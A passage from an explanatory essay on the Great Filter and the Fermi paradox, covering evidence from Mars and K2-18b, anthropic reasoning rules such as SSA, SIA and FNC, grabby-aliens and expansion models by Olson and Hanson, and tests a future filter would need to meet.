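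Newer measurements have strengthened the evidence for organic matter but haven't shown where it came from. Gohd (2026), in *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?*, reported hundreds of detections in two mudstones, the most robust in the crater so far. The molecules could still come from nonbiological chemistry. According to Inyama (2026), in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*, scientists can settle the question only with samples returned to Earth. Hurowitz and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about the minerals.

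For now, the rock should hardly change anyone's view of the filter. The example with no travel between planets began with a 5 per cent chance that Mars had life of its own. If the rock raises that chance to 10 per cent, the probability of a future filter rises from 20 to about 21 per cent.

### The disputed gas on K2-18b

The planet K2-18b orbits a red dwarf and has about 8.6 times Earth's mass and 2.6 times its radius. In 2023, Nikku Madhusudhan and colleagues used the James Webb Space Telescope to detect methane and carbon dioxide in the planet's atmosphere, and reported a tentative sign of dimethyl sulfide. On Earth, this gas comes overwhelmingly from living things, especially marine plankton. A further claim in 2025 also involved a related gas, dimethyl disulfide.

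Astronomers look for these gases in starlight that has passed through the planet's atmosphere, where each gas absorbs particular wavelengths. The signals are faint and many molecules absorb at similar wavelengths. *A water-rich interior in the temperate sub-Neptune K2-18 b revealed by JWST* (2025) added four observations and found only marginal signs of dimethyl sulfide. No version of the analysis favoured the gas by more than three standard deviations, a modest threshold for such a claim, and the figure stayed below about two without an unusually strong haze. *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (2025) tested 650 molecules and found moderate evidence for many of them, which suggests that the data can't yet single one out.

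The dispute continued in 2026. *Organosulfur Chemistry on sub-Neptunes* (2026) calls the statistical evidence "highly disputed" and notes that scientists also disagree about whether K2-18b could have a water ocean. The planet's size and mass would fit a ball of magma under a thick layer of hydrogen equally well. According to *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026), one analysis found the data only 1.3 times as probable with dimethyl sulfide in the model as without it. Someone who had given the gas a 10 per cent chance of being there would now give it 13 per cent. Even a firm detection might not mean life, since researchers are still working out whether chemistry alone could produce dimethyl sulfide on the planet.

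## Does our own existence suggest that the filter lies ahead?

Our own existence may be evidence that life is common, because life was more likely to arise on Earth if it arises often. But Carter argued that observers would find life in their past however rare it was, so our existence may not be evidence either way. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, an EA Forum post, notes that there is no consensus on which reading is right.

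If our existence is evidence that civilisations at our stage are common, then less of the filter is behind us, so more of it must be ahead.

### Two rules for counting observers

Suppose an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she creates one person, in a room with a red door. If it lands tails, she creates ten people in ten rooms, one with a red door and nine with blue doors. You wake up in one of the rooms and can't yet see the door. How likely is it that the coin landed tails?

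Suppose a fair coin toss creates one person if it lands heads and ten if it lands tails, and you wake up as one of the people created. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all actual observers in a chosen reference class. Somebody wakes up either way, so the probability of tails stays at 50 per cent. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in your situation they contain. Tails produces ten times as many people who might be you, so its probability rises to 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

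Now you see that your door is red. This was certain if the coin landed heads, but had only a one in ten chance if it landed tails. The probability of tails therefore falls from 50 to 9 per cent under SSA, and from 91 back to 50 per cent under SIA.

The reference class is the group you imagine yourself drawn from. The 9 per cent figure depends on including everyone in the experiment. If the class includes only people behind red doors, you learn nothing from the colour of your door, and the probability of tails stays at 50 per cent. The details of the coin and the rooms don't determine which class to use.

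SIA avoids this problem. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, shows why. Let |*C*| be the number of observers in the reference class under some hypothesis, and |*D*| the number who have the same evidence as you. People who use SIA normally combine it with SSA, so they multiply the hypothesis's prior probability by |*C*| and then by the chance of being one of the |*D*|:

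$$\text{prior} \times |C| \times \frac{|D|}{|C|} = \text{prior} \times |D|$$

The size of the reference class cancels out. Neal prefers a third rule, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC). It treats everything you remember as evidence, but only as evidence that somebody somewhere has exactly those memories. Such a person is more likely to exist if more people are in circumstances like yours, so FNC usually agrees with SIA.

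### Grace's three worlds

Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, an undergraduate thesis, applied all three rules to the Great Filter. Katja Grace had already published the argument from SIA on a blog that year, with a diagram of three possible worlds. Each world has three planets, and life can pass through three stages, of which ours is the middle one. In every world exactly one planet reaches the last stage. The worlds differ only in where the other two planets fail:

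| Where the filter lies | Planets that reach the first stage | Planets that reach our stage | Planets that reach the last stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the first stage and ours | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Between our stage and the last | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Suppose that the three worlds are initially equally likely, and that each planet has the same population at each stage it reaches. Under SIA, we first multiply each world's probability by its total population, which gives odds of 3:5:7. We then multiply by the share of observers who are at our stage, the middle one. That share is 1/3 in the first world, 1/5 in the second and 3/7 in the third, so the odds become 1:1:3. The probability that the filter lies ahead rises from 33 to 60 per cent.

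The shift is this small only because there are so few planets. With a million planets, of which one still reaches the last stage, the odds would be 1:1:1,000,000, and the probability of a future filter would be 99.9998 per cent. In Grace's argument, the silence sets a minimum for the total filter, and SIA makes a small past filter more likely because that allows more civilisations at our stage. The future filter must then be large enough to bring the total up to the minimum.

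Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, derived a more general version. Let *r* be the rate at which civilisations at our stage appear and *q* the chance that one of them goes on to expand. The share of space that no expansion has reached is e^(−*krq*), where *k* depends on how fast expansions travel and how long they have had. SIA weights each combination of *r* and *q* by the number of civilisations that appear in unoccupied space, which is proportional to *r*e^(−*krq*). If *r* is so uncertain that every power of ten is equally likely, its prior density is proportional to 1/*r*, and adding up over all values of *r* gives

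$$\int r\,e^{-krq}\,\frac{dr}{r} \approx \frac{1}{kq}$$

SIA therefore divides the prior probability of each value of *q* by *q*. Suppose we are 99 per cent sure that half of all civilisations at our stage expand, and give a 1 per cent chance to a danger that stops all but one in a million. The weights become 0.99 ÷ 0.5, or about 2, and 0.01 ÷ 0.000001, or 10,000, so the danger is now 99.98 per cent probable. Its odds have risen by a factor of 500,000. Under the ranges chosen by Sandberg and colleagues, the silence alone could raise the odds of doom by a factor of at most 2.6.

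Olson and Ord show that, under SIA, we cannot take comfort in assuming that *q* is low only because most civilisations prefer to stay at home. If *q* is the chance of surviving multiplied by the chance that survivors expand, SIA lowers our estimate of both. It also lowers our estimate of the chance of passing each independent hazard that all civilisations must face.

Neal had reached a much milder conclusion from FNC in 2006. He assigned a prior average of 11.1 per cent to a single factor in the chance that a civilisation makes itself known to others, such as its chance of avoiding self-destruction. Conditioning on the silence and on his own existence lowered the average only to between 8.9 and 9.7 per cent in his examples. The drop was small mainly because Neal started with bell curves that give almost no weight to extremely low chances, so FNC had little weight there to increase. SIA makes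 a near-universal danger look almost certain only to someone who already took that danger seriously.

### The doomsday argument

SSA can also lead to pessimism even without considering aliens. About 60 billion humans have been born so far. Suppose the eventual total is equally likely to be 200 billion or 200 trillion. If you reason as if you were drawn at random from all humans who will ever live, your chance of being number 60 billion is 1,000 times as high with the smaller total. That shifts the odds from even to 1,000 to 1 that humanity will end early. This is the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie attributes to Carter.

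The doomsday argument has the same structure as the red door example. People with early birth ranks exist whether the total number of humans is small or large, and the later humans correspond to the people behind blue doors. SIA cancels the argument because it favours the larger total by the same factor of 1,000. Grace's post *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* explains why SIA does not cancel the version based on the filter. In the doomsday argument, the hypotheses differ only in the number of later humans, and you know you are not one of them. In the filter version, the hypotheses also differ in the number of civilisations at our stage, and for all we know we could be in any of those. SSA can favour worlds with more of these civilisations, and SIA strengthens that effect.

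What SSA implies about the filter depends on the reference class. These are the results for Grace's three worlds, with equal populations at each stage:

| Rule and reference class | Filter before the first stage | Filter between the first stage and ours | Filter ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, our stage only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| SSA, our stage and the earlier one | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| SSA, our stage and the later one | 29% | 29% | 43% |
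| SSA, all stages | 35% | 21% | 45% |
| SIA | 20% | 20% | 60% |

According to Grace's summary of the thesis, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, SSA directly changes the probability only of filter steps between stages that are at least partly inside the reference class. Among those, it favours smaller steps in the past and larger ones in the future. SIA and FNC also make a larger future filter more probable, and they don't require a reference class. Grace concludes that we should expect more danger ahead as long as we are confident that one of the three rules is correct. But someone who uses SSA and counts only observers at our stage, as in the top row of the table, has no reason to change their estimate.

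SSA can also have a stronger effect than the table shows. An expanding civilisation would probably have far more members than all the civilisations at earlier stages combined. Each of Grace's worlds contains one such civilisation, so the total number of observers would be nearly the same in all three. The chance of being at our stage would then depend almost entirely on how many planets reach it, and SSA with a reference class of all observers would give the same odds as SIA, 1:1:3.

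*Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* argues that if even a modest share of civilisations grow to fill their galaxies, nearly all observers belong to these large civilisations, so we should expect to belong to one too, but we don't. The paper suggests that either "only infinitesimally few civilizations grow to large size" or something is wrong with this use of anthropic reasoning, and does not choose between them.

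### A universe 63 per cent full

Kipping applied both rules to his model of expansion between galaxies. Under SSA, knowing only that we exist in an unoccupied region gives us little evidence about how full the universe is. Even a universe that is 99.9 per cent full has gaps, and observers like us would all live in them.

SIA gives a definite answer. Kipping assumes that civilisations like ours appear in proportion to the launch rate λ, and only in the unoccupied share of the universe. The number of them today is then

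$$N_{\text{obs}} \propto \lambda\,e^{-k\lambda}$$

Few civilisations arise if λ is low, but if it is high, expansions have already taken most of the places where civilisations could arise. The number of civilisations that arise is highest when *k*λ is 1, and the occupied share is then 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent.

Kipping keeps the ratio of launches to civilisations fixed, while Grace's argument depends on that ratio being uncertain, but their results are compatible. SIA gives most weight to a universe about 63 per cent full, whatever the chance *q* that a civilisation expands. A smaller *q* lets more civilisations arise before the universe reaches that level, so SIA also favours a small *q*. It does not favour a *q* of exactly zero over one so low that expansions leave nearly all of space empty.

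Kipping warns that his calculation takes the present date as given. Some versions of SIA count moments of experience across the whole history of the universe, and a proper calculation would need to include how star formation declines and how long civilisations last. Olson and Ord also use SIA to predict how fast civilisations expand, a prediction that sky surveys could help test.

### Does SIA prove too much?

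The usual objection to SIA is that it favours hypotheses that predict more observers, without limit. Neal describes Bostrom's example of the presumptuous philosopher, in which two theories of the universe fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but one predicts ten trillion intelligent species and the other predicts ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA considers the first theory a trillion times as probable. If experiments then seem to refute it, she will hardly care, because the chance that the experimenters made a mistake or cheated is much greater than one in a trillion. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* notes that SIA makes it certain that the universe is infinite, unless an infinite universe is logically impossible.

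Neal's defence is that the example combines two questions: how large the universe is, and how densely observers occur within it. He finds no clear answer for theories that differ on size. For theories that differ on density, he thinks it is correct to favour more observers, but only up to a limit set by the silence, since too many civilisations would have interfered with each other. Grace's argument needs only the comparison of densities, so a reader could reject what SIA implies about infinite universes and still accept what it implies about the filter.

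Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, find the preference unreasonable even for densities. They imagine Alice, who has spent her whole life in a prison cell and has never looked at the sky. She starts out thinking that the share of suitable planets that develop life is equally likely to be any power of ten, down to some very low limit. Under FNC, her own existence still makes her 99.9 per cent sure that more than one suitable planet in a thousand has life.

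Their alternative, full indexical conditioning, uses two pieces of evidence: that somebody with Alice's memories exists, and that she is that person out of all *M* observers in the universe. If each observer has a tiny chance ε of having her memories, the probability of both is

$$\varepsilon M \times \frac{1}{M} = \varepsilon \qquad \text{for } M \geq 1$$

The number of observers cancels, leaving only the requirement that there be at least one. If there are *N* suitable planets, Alice can rule out only that the chance of observers arising on each planet is well below 1/*N*. This supports Carter's view that we can learn very little from our existence about how common life is.

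However, this does not rule out a future filter. Alice cannot learn from her cell what stage her civilisation has reached, but we know ours. For Grace's three worlds, the rule of Brewer and colleagues gives the same answers as SSA with a class of all observers. They argue that the choice of class does not affect the conclusions as long as it is broad enough for the question, and a question about all three stages would seem to need a class that includes all three. The probability of a future filter would then be 45 per cent if the stages had equal populations, and close to SIA's 60 per cent if the last stage were much more populous than the others.

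### Does SIA suggest that we are simulated?

Xu (2021) gives a different reply in a post based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, arguing that anyone who applies SIA this far should also apply it to simulated people. A civilisation that had spread through space could use a small part of its resources to simulate people at our stage on computers. If these people had experiences like ours, they would count as observers under SIA. Xu supposes that they might outnumber, by a trillion to one, the observers in a universe full of civilisations that never expand. SIA would then favour expansion with simulations over Grace's scenario by the same factor. Even someone who initially thought such simulations a million times less likely than Grace's scenario would then favour them by a million to one.

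On this view, SIA favours worlds where expanding civilisations have taken nearly all the available resources, since those worlds can contain the most simulations. Once expansion is common enough for that, making it more common barely changes the weight SIA gives a world. SIA therefore gives no strong reason to expect a future filter for civilisations outside simulations.

This is a good objection to using SIA selectively, but it is not very reassuring. If we assume that we are not simulated, we no longer count simulated people, and Grace's argument applies again. If we are simulated, a detailed simulation of a civilisation spread across many stars would take far more computing power than one of an early civilisation, so ours would probably stop before we got that far. Someone who cares mainly about the long-term future might also plan for the case in which we are not simulated, because our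 decisions would have much larger effects in that case.

### Choices instead of probabilities

Xu does not endorse SIA and would prefer something closer to Armstrong's approach in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011). Armstrong asks what people in these situations should do, without trying to settle what probabilities they should assign.

Before anyone in the coin and ten rooms example has seen a door, the experimenter offers everyone the same bet. Each person wins £1 if the coin landed tails and loses £3 if it landed heads. Everyone has the same evidence and reasons in the same way, so they will all make the same choice. If they all accept, the group wins £10 on tails and loses £3 on heads. Someone who wants to maximise the group's total winnings should accept, because the expected gain is £3.50. Someone who cares about the average per person should refuse, because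 the expected loss is £1. Caring about the total leads to the same choice as believing SIA, and caring about the average leads to the same choice as believing SSA, even though the calculations for the total and the average use only the coin's 50 per cent probability.

The same method applies to the filter. Suppose that in one world the filter is in the past, and the only civilisation at our stage has a 50 per cent chance of expanding. In another world the filter is in the future, and a million civilisations at our stage each have a one in two million chance of expanding. A precaution that raises every civilisation's chance by a tenth adds an average of 0.05 expanding civilisations in either world, so the two worlds matter equally to someone who cares about that total. A believer in SIA would make the same choice, because the world with the future filter is a million times as probable but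 the precaution raises our own chance by only a millionth as much there. If the precaution mainly benefits the people alive when a civilisation takes it, the world with a million civilisations matters far more.

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory does not always match SIA, even for people who care about total welfare. A comment on *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* compares a theory on which life is certain on Earth and absent everywhere else with one on which every planet has a 50 per cent chance of life. SIA favours the Earth-only theory by two to one, because that theory makes our exact situation certain. Anthropic decision theory gives more weight to the other theory, because it implies many more beings who reason as we do and so make similar choices.

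### The price of each position

Anyone who uses SIA to predict a future filter has to accept extreme confidence in populous universes, and probably in simulations. Someone who prefers SSA with a broad reference class avoids this but has to accept the doomsday argument and some similarly odd conclusions. For example, if a disaster left one survivor who knew she was the last human, she would have reason to think that fewer people had ever lived than she would otherwise have thought. Brewer and colleagues accept this conclusion and point out that any statistical method misleads the few people who happen to get unusual data.

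A narrow reference class avoids both kinds of pessimism, but its defenders need a reason to limit the class to our stage. If they limit it further, to people who have exactly our evidence, then in a universe large enough for somebody to observe almost anything, they cannot use any observation to determine which theory is true. Anthropic decision theory doesn't require choosing a reference class, but it leaves open how likely a future filter is. Its recommendations also depend on what we value.

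Hanson had accepted SIA partly because it blocks the doomsday argument. In *Beware future filters* he wrote that Grace's argument had made him "drastically increase" his estimate of existential risk and had made him more eager to build refuges, though he still thought that almost all of the filter was probably in the past. He proposed estimating the chance of a future filter under each rule and weighting each estimate by how plausible the rule is. Suppose we think there is a 10 per cent chance that the correct rule makes a future filter practically certain, and would otherwise put the chance of one at 20 per cent. The combined probability is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100, or 28 per cent.

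## Could expanding civilisations exist out of our sight?

Expanding civilisations could already occupy much of the universe without our seeing any. If they spread at nearly the speed of light, the light that would reveal them arrives only shortly before they do. Observers like us arise only in places these civilisations have not yet reached, and in most of those places their light may not have arrived yet either.

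### A short warning

Suppose an expansion starts 100,000 light years away, roughly the width of the Galaxy, and its front moves at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light. Light from the start of the expansion takes 100,000 years to reach us and the front takes about 100,100, so we would have about 100 years' warning. If the front moved at half the speed of light, we would have 100,000 years. The warning grows with distance. A front that started a billion light years away at 99.9 per cent of light speed would arrive about a million years after its light, if we ignore the expansion of the universe.

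The physicist S. Jay Olson worked out how often observers should find themselves in that interval. Light that set out on a given date in the past has reached us from everywhere inside a sphere around us. A front that set out on the same date at a fraction *v* of light speed would have reached us only from inside a smaller sphere, with *v*³ times the volume. No expansion can have begun in the smaller sphere, because our Galaxy would already be occupied. Any expansion we can see must have begun in the shell between the two, which holds 1 − *v*³ of the larger sphere's volume. The shell holds 87.5 per cent of that volume at half the speed of light, but only 3 per cent at 99 per cent of light speed.

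Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, turned this into a formula. If expansions have occupied a share *h* of the universe, the chance that we can see at least one is

$$p = 1 - (1 - h)^{1/v^3 - 1}$$

| Speed of the fronts | 1% of the universe occupied | 50% occupied | 99.9% occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
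| 50% | 7% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 23% | 92% |
| 99% | 0.03% | 2% | 19% |

The formula assumes that an expansion becomes visible as soon as it starts, but probes would need time to build anything large enough for us to notice. If that took more than a million years, the front in the example above, which starts a billion light years away, would reach us before we saw anything.

This selection effect weakens the silence as evidence, but it does not replace the Great Filter. If we take for granted that we live in an unoccupied place, the silence limits only the number of expansions that began in the shell. The number that began anywhere in our past light cone could then be larger by a factor of 1/(1 − *v*³), which is about 34 at 99 per cent of light speed and about 330 at 99.9 per cent. That removes between 1.5 and 2.5 of Hanson's 22 powers of ten. Even that reduction would mean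 that practically the whole universe is full and we live in one of the last gaps.

### What our date suggests

The effect shows how many expansions we could have missed, but not how many there are. Olson uses models to estimate the actual number from when humanity appeared. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2014) describes expansions as spheres that appear at random and grow until they meet, like bubbles in a boiling liquid. The geometry is the same whether an expansion is a deliberate project or the result of an AI accident.

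If expansions were very common, they would have filled most of the universe long ago, and humanity would be one of the last civilisations to arise in an empty galaxy. Olson (2015), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, therefore assumed how late humanity arose and calculated how often expanding civilisations would have to appear for that to be true. He modelled 81 scenarios, combining three degrees of lateness, nine expansion speeds and three histories of habitable planets. In nearly all of them, we would have to look at least 250 million light years away to expect to see one civilisation. In every scenario where civilisations expanded at 90 per cent of light speed, the expected number visible at any distance was below one.

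According to *The Search for Technosignatures*, the regions occupied by expanding civilisations would typically be about a billion light years away. Many of the galaxies in Huang and colleagues' waste-heat survey are much closer, so a similar search could easily miss these civilisations.

These estimates assume that humanity's date is reasonably typical, which is a form of SSA. In *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, Olson (2020) instead used SIA and treated every order of magnitude for the rate at which expansions begin as equally likely. On these assumptions, the chance that we can see at least one expanding civilisation is exactly 1 − *v*³, where *v* is the expansion speed as a fraction of light speed. At 90 per cent of light speed, the chance is 27 per cent.

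### Grabby aliens

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, proposed a similar model that became much better known. They call expanding civilisations "grabby". In the model, these civilisations all spread at the same speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, and stop only where they meet each other. No new grabby civilisation can begin inside an occupied region. The chance that one has begun in a small region of empty space by time *t* after the Big Bang is

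$$\left(\frac{t}{k}\right)^n$$

The model has three parameters: the power *n*, the timescale *k* and the speed of expansion.

The power *n* comes from Carter's hard-steps model, in which the chance of completing *n* hard steps grows as the *n*th power of the time available. Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, which suggests about four hard steps, but life took only about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12 or 13. Hanson and colleagues use six as a cautious middle value and consider anything from three to 12 plausible.

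To find *k*, they assume that our date is a typical one for a grabby civilisation to begin, even if humanity never becomes one. They compare this to standing on a strange planet and sensing from the way things move that you could jump 1.3 metres. You can infer without jumping that gravity is weak there. The comparison works only if we could have started an expansion at about this time, and they assume we have at least some chance of doing so within ten million years.

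In the model, a third to a half of the universe is occupied when a typical grabby civilisation begins, and most visible occupied regions would look far larger than the full Moon. If *n* is six and the fronts move at half the speed of light, more than three quarters of new grabby civilisations can already see another one. We see none, so Hanson and colleagues conclude that the fronts move faster than half the speed of light.

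With these values, grabby civilisations occupy 40 to 50 per cent of the universe today. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, including small ones. If our descendants also expand, they should meet another grabby civilisation in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

### Is humanity early?

Hanson and colleagues' main evidence that grabby civilisations exist is that humanity seems to have appeared very early. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but about 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, and the smallest red dwarfs can last some 20 trillion years. If planets around these longer-lived stars stay habitable for much longer than Earth, life on them is far more likely to complete several hard steps, so most civilisations should arise there, far in the future.

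Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Grabby civilisations would explain why we are here so early. If they will soon fill the universe, no civilisation can arise in an empty region later, so any that sees an empty sky must be early.

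Another explanation, which Kipping put forward in a video, is that planets around red dwarfs may be unable to produce creatures like us. Flares can strip away their atmospheres, for example. Hanson and colleagues reply that such problems might block only the route that life took on Earth, and that life on ocean worlds would avoid most of them. However, their own figures depend heavily on these planets. If no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, humanity can still be among the earliest 10 per cent or so of civilisations with six hard steps, but that is only mildly surprising.

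The argument also depends on the steps being hard. If Mills and colleagues are right that humans had to wait for oxygen, the argument is weaker, and Kipping thinks this criticism weakens the whole grabby aliens model. It affects Olson's models less, which use the planet formation rate and a delay for evolution. Kipping's own model of how probes fill the universe does not use hard steps either.

Tristan Cook, who replicated and extended the grabby aliens model in 2022, found a different problem. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps by treating humanity as typical of civilisations on planets that last as long as Earth, but they call humanity early by comparing it with civilisations on all planets, including very long-lived ones. Cook argues that if we use the second comparison throughout, our presence on a short-lived planet is strong evidence against there being both many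 hard steps and many long-lived habitable planets. That would largely remove the puzzle of why we are so early, without any need for grabby civilisations.

In *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, Hanson answered that this repeats a point from the original paper, which was that without a deadline, either the number of hard steps or the lifetime of habitable planets has to be low, and that the deadline is an alternative to both. He also objected that Cook's main assumptions favoured few hard steps and short lifetimes from the start. Cook's median limit on how long planets stay habitable was about 10 billion years, whereas Hanson puts the actual median planet lifetime at 5,000 billion.

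Hanson is right that a deadline would explain why we appeared when we did. But we cannot determine from the date alone which explanation is correct, so it is good evidence for grabby civilisations only if we have separate reasons to think that evolving intelligence takes many hard steps and that planets around red dwarfs can produce intelligent life.

### Quiet civilisations and our own chances

Hanson and colleagues call civilisations that never expand "quiet". They conclude that if there are *R* quiet civilisations for every grabby one, and grabby civilisations start out quiet, then a civilisation like ours has about a 1/*R* chance of becoming grabby. Their model already estimates the number of grabby civilisations, so an estimate of the number of quiet ones also gives an estimate of *R*.

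| To expect one other quiet civilisation | *R* must be more than | A civilisation's chance of becoming grabby is then below |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhere in the universe, with its light reaching us now | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| In our Galaxy at any time so far | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| In our Galaxy and active now | 10 million | 1 in 10 million |

These figures are for six hard steps, fronts that move at close to light speed, and quiet civilisations that last a million years. If they last only 100,000 years, the first and third values of *R* are ten times as high.

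Detecting a living civilisation in our Galaxy would suggest that our own chance of expanding is tiny. Someone who thinks we have a one in 100 chance of expanding should expect only about 0.01 other civilisations in the whole history of the Galaxy. A low chance of becoming grabby need not mean extinction, but Hanson and colleagues note that many civilisations may fail to expand because they are unable to.

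The astrophysicist Avi Loeb took the model to mean that humanity's chance is less than one in 10,000. Hanson replied in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* that this reverses the argument. If there has never been another civilisation in our Galaxy, 10,000 is an upper limit on *R*, and our chance could be high. The paper itself does not estimate *R*.

Kipping favours a view that implies a very high *R*. He suggests that intelligence may be almost inevitable on planets like Earth, given a few billion years, and that civilisations almost never become grabby. Hanson calls this very bad news about our future.

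### How the counting rule changes the answer

Cook's extension shows how far the conclusions depend on the disputed rules for counting observers. He started from three sets of assumptions about how easily civilisations arise, and updated each on the date of our arrival and on the absence of any visible grabby civilisation. These are the resulting probabilities that we are alone in the observable universe:

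| Rule | Civilisations arise easily | Middle assumptions | Civilisations arise rarely |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, only observers in civilisations that have not expanded | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| SSA, all observers | 64% | 85% | 92% |

Under SIA, other grabby civilisations will almost certainly occupy part of the space our descendants could reach, while under SSA there are probably none. Cook notes that Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the rule in the second row, so his result contradicts theirs. But the SSA figures depend heavily on how long planets stay habitable. If we were certain that planets around long-lived stars can produce civilisations, SSA would also favour grabby civilisations, because the deadline they impose would make our date less unusual.

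Under Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which Cook also applied, someone who wants to maximise total welfare should act as if other grabby civilisations almost certainly exist, while someone who cares about average welfare should usually act as if they don't exist.

Even under SIA, we are unlikely to encounter a grabby civilisation soon. In one of Cook's simulated universes, which fits the evidence especially well, grabby civilisations already occupy 22 per cent of space, but the chance that light from one will first reach us in the next hundred years is only about one in 20 million.

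### What an empty sky would tell us

Olson and Ord asked how a thorough survey of the sky should change our estimates of *q*, the chance that a civilisation at our stage expands, and *v*, the highest practical speed of expansion. Even before a survey, SIA makes low values of *q* more likely. It also divides the prior probability of each speed by *v*³, because slower expansion leaves more room for civilisations like ours.

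The effect on speed is large. Suppose we think it equally likely that the highest practical speed is 10 or 90 per cent of light speed. SIA favours the slower speed by (0.9/0.1)³, or 729 to 1. But if expansions are slow, we should be able to see many of them, so an empty sky counts against low speeds. If a survey would detect a share *F* of the expansions whose light has reached us, and it finds none, we should divide the prior probability of each speed by

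$$v^3 + F(1 - v^3)$$

| Share of expansions the survey would detect | Probability of the slower speed if it finds none |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 100% | 50% |

A perfect survey that found nothing would cancel the effect of SIA on speed, but it would leave the estimate of *q* unchanged, as would a survey that found some expansions. Either result would be evidence only about the rate of expansions, which is *q* multiplied by the rate at which civilisations at our stage appear. The second rate is so uncertain that it could account for the whole result. According to Olson and Ord, humanity itself beginning to expand would restore our original estimate of *q*, which would be too late to help us prepare for the dangers.

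The prediction about speed might still provide an earlier test. If engineers find that spacecraft can travel much faster than SIA suggests, that would count against this use of SIA and therefore its pessimistic conclusion about survival. Olson and Ord mention Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send small probes at 20 per cent of light speed. However, they do not estimate how many expansions existing surveys should have detected, and the table shows that even a survey with a 10 per cent detection rate would greatly weaken the prediction.

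Their result also weakens Hanson and colleagues' inference that grabby civilisations expand fast. Hanson and colleagues first use when humanity appeared to estimate how common these civilisations are, and then need high speeds to explain why we see none. Under SIA, a completely empty sky would only return us to our initial beliefs about their speed.

Loeb objects that travel close to the speed of light would need unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. Hanson answers that he inferred the high speed from the data rather than assuming it. But that inference holds only if grabby civilisations are common and easy to see. If such speeds proved impossible, the empty sky would be evidence that one of those two assumptions is wrong.

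*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* rejects the assumption that expanding civilisations are easy to see, and suggests that they could spread without visibly changing whole galaxies. Hanson and colleagues consider a similar possibility, in which occupied regions look only slightly different from empty ones. In that case, we could infer nothing from the silence about how fast civilisations expand, and slow expansions could be common. To find them, astronomers could search the sky for large, faint circular borders with slightly different galaxies on either side.

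## What kinds of danger could stop nearly every civilisation?

If the steps that led to us are not improbable enough to explain the Great Silence, something ahead must stop almost every civilisation that reaches our stage. Most familiar disasters could not do this, because some civilisations would escape them.

### Four tests

A danger can be the future filter only if it meets four conditions:

- It stops almost every civilisation, whatever its biology and politics.
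- It acts before the civilisation has spread too widely for one disaster to end it.
- It leaves nothing that we would have seen.
- It has left us alive so far.

Suppose a million civilisations have reached our stage. A danger that kills 99 per cent of them leaves 10,000 to expand. To reduce the expected number to one, the danger has to stop all but one in a million.

Unusual civilisations therefore matter more than typical ones. If a share *w*ᵢ of *M* civilisations belong to type *i*, and each of those has a chance *s*ᵢ of getting through, the expected number that expand is

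$$M\,(w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots)$$

Suppose one civilisation in a thousand has some trait that gives it a 50% chance of surviving a danger. Even if the danger kills every civilisation without the trait, about 500 out of a million will survive.

The timing matters because a civilisation becomes harder to destroy as it spreads. Hanson points out that to destroy a civilisation, a war would probably have to happen before it spread across its planetary system, unless the war could destroy its sun. Once it had settled many stars, survivors elsewhere could resettle any colony that failed.

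A temporary collapse is not enough either. Bostrom notes that civilisations on older planets could have failed a thousand times and still have reached Earth hundreds of millions of years ago. Even extinction might only cause a delay. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson argues that almost any disaster would leave some life on Earth, which would have another 1.5 billion years to produce something like humans again. He thinks it would probably succeed, because he doubts that evolution has passed any very improbable step in the last half billion years. If language was such a step, a second technological species would be much less likely.

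If a danger comes with technology, the evolution of later intelligent species on the same planet would help little, because each would face the same danger. If it destroys 99 per cent of civilisations and each planet produces five in succession, 4.9 per cent of planets eventually produce a survivor. If it destroys all but one in a million, a planet's chance of producing a survivor is still only about five in a million.

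### Asteroids and exploding stars

Bostrom sets natural disasters aside because they strike at random, so some civilisations would escape them. The rate of large impacts supports this. An asteroid or comet about 10 kilometres across, like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, hits Earth roughly once in 100 million years (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?*, 2026). Even a civilisation that took a million years to expand would have a 99 per cent chance of avoiding such an impact.

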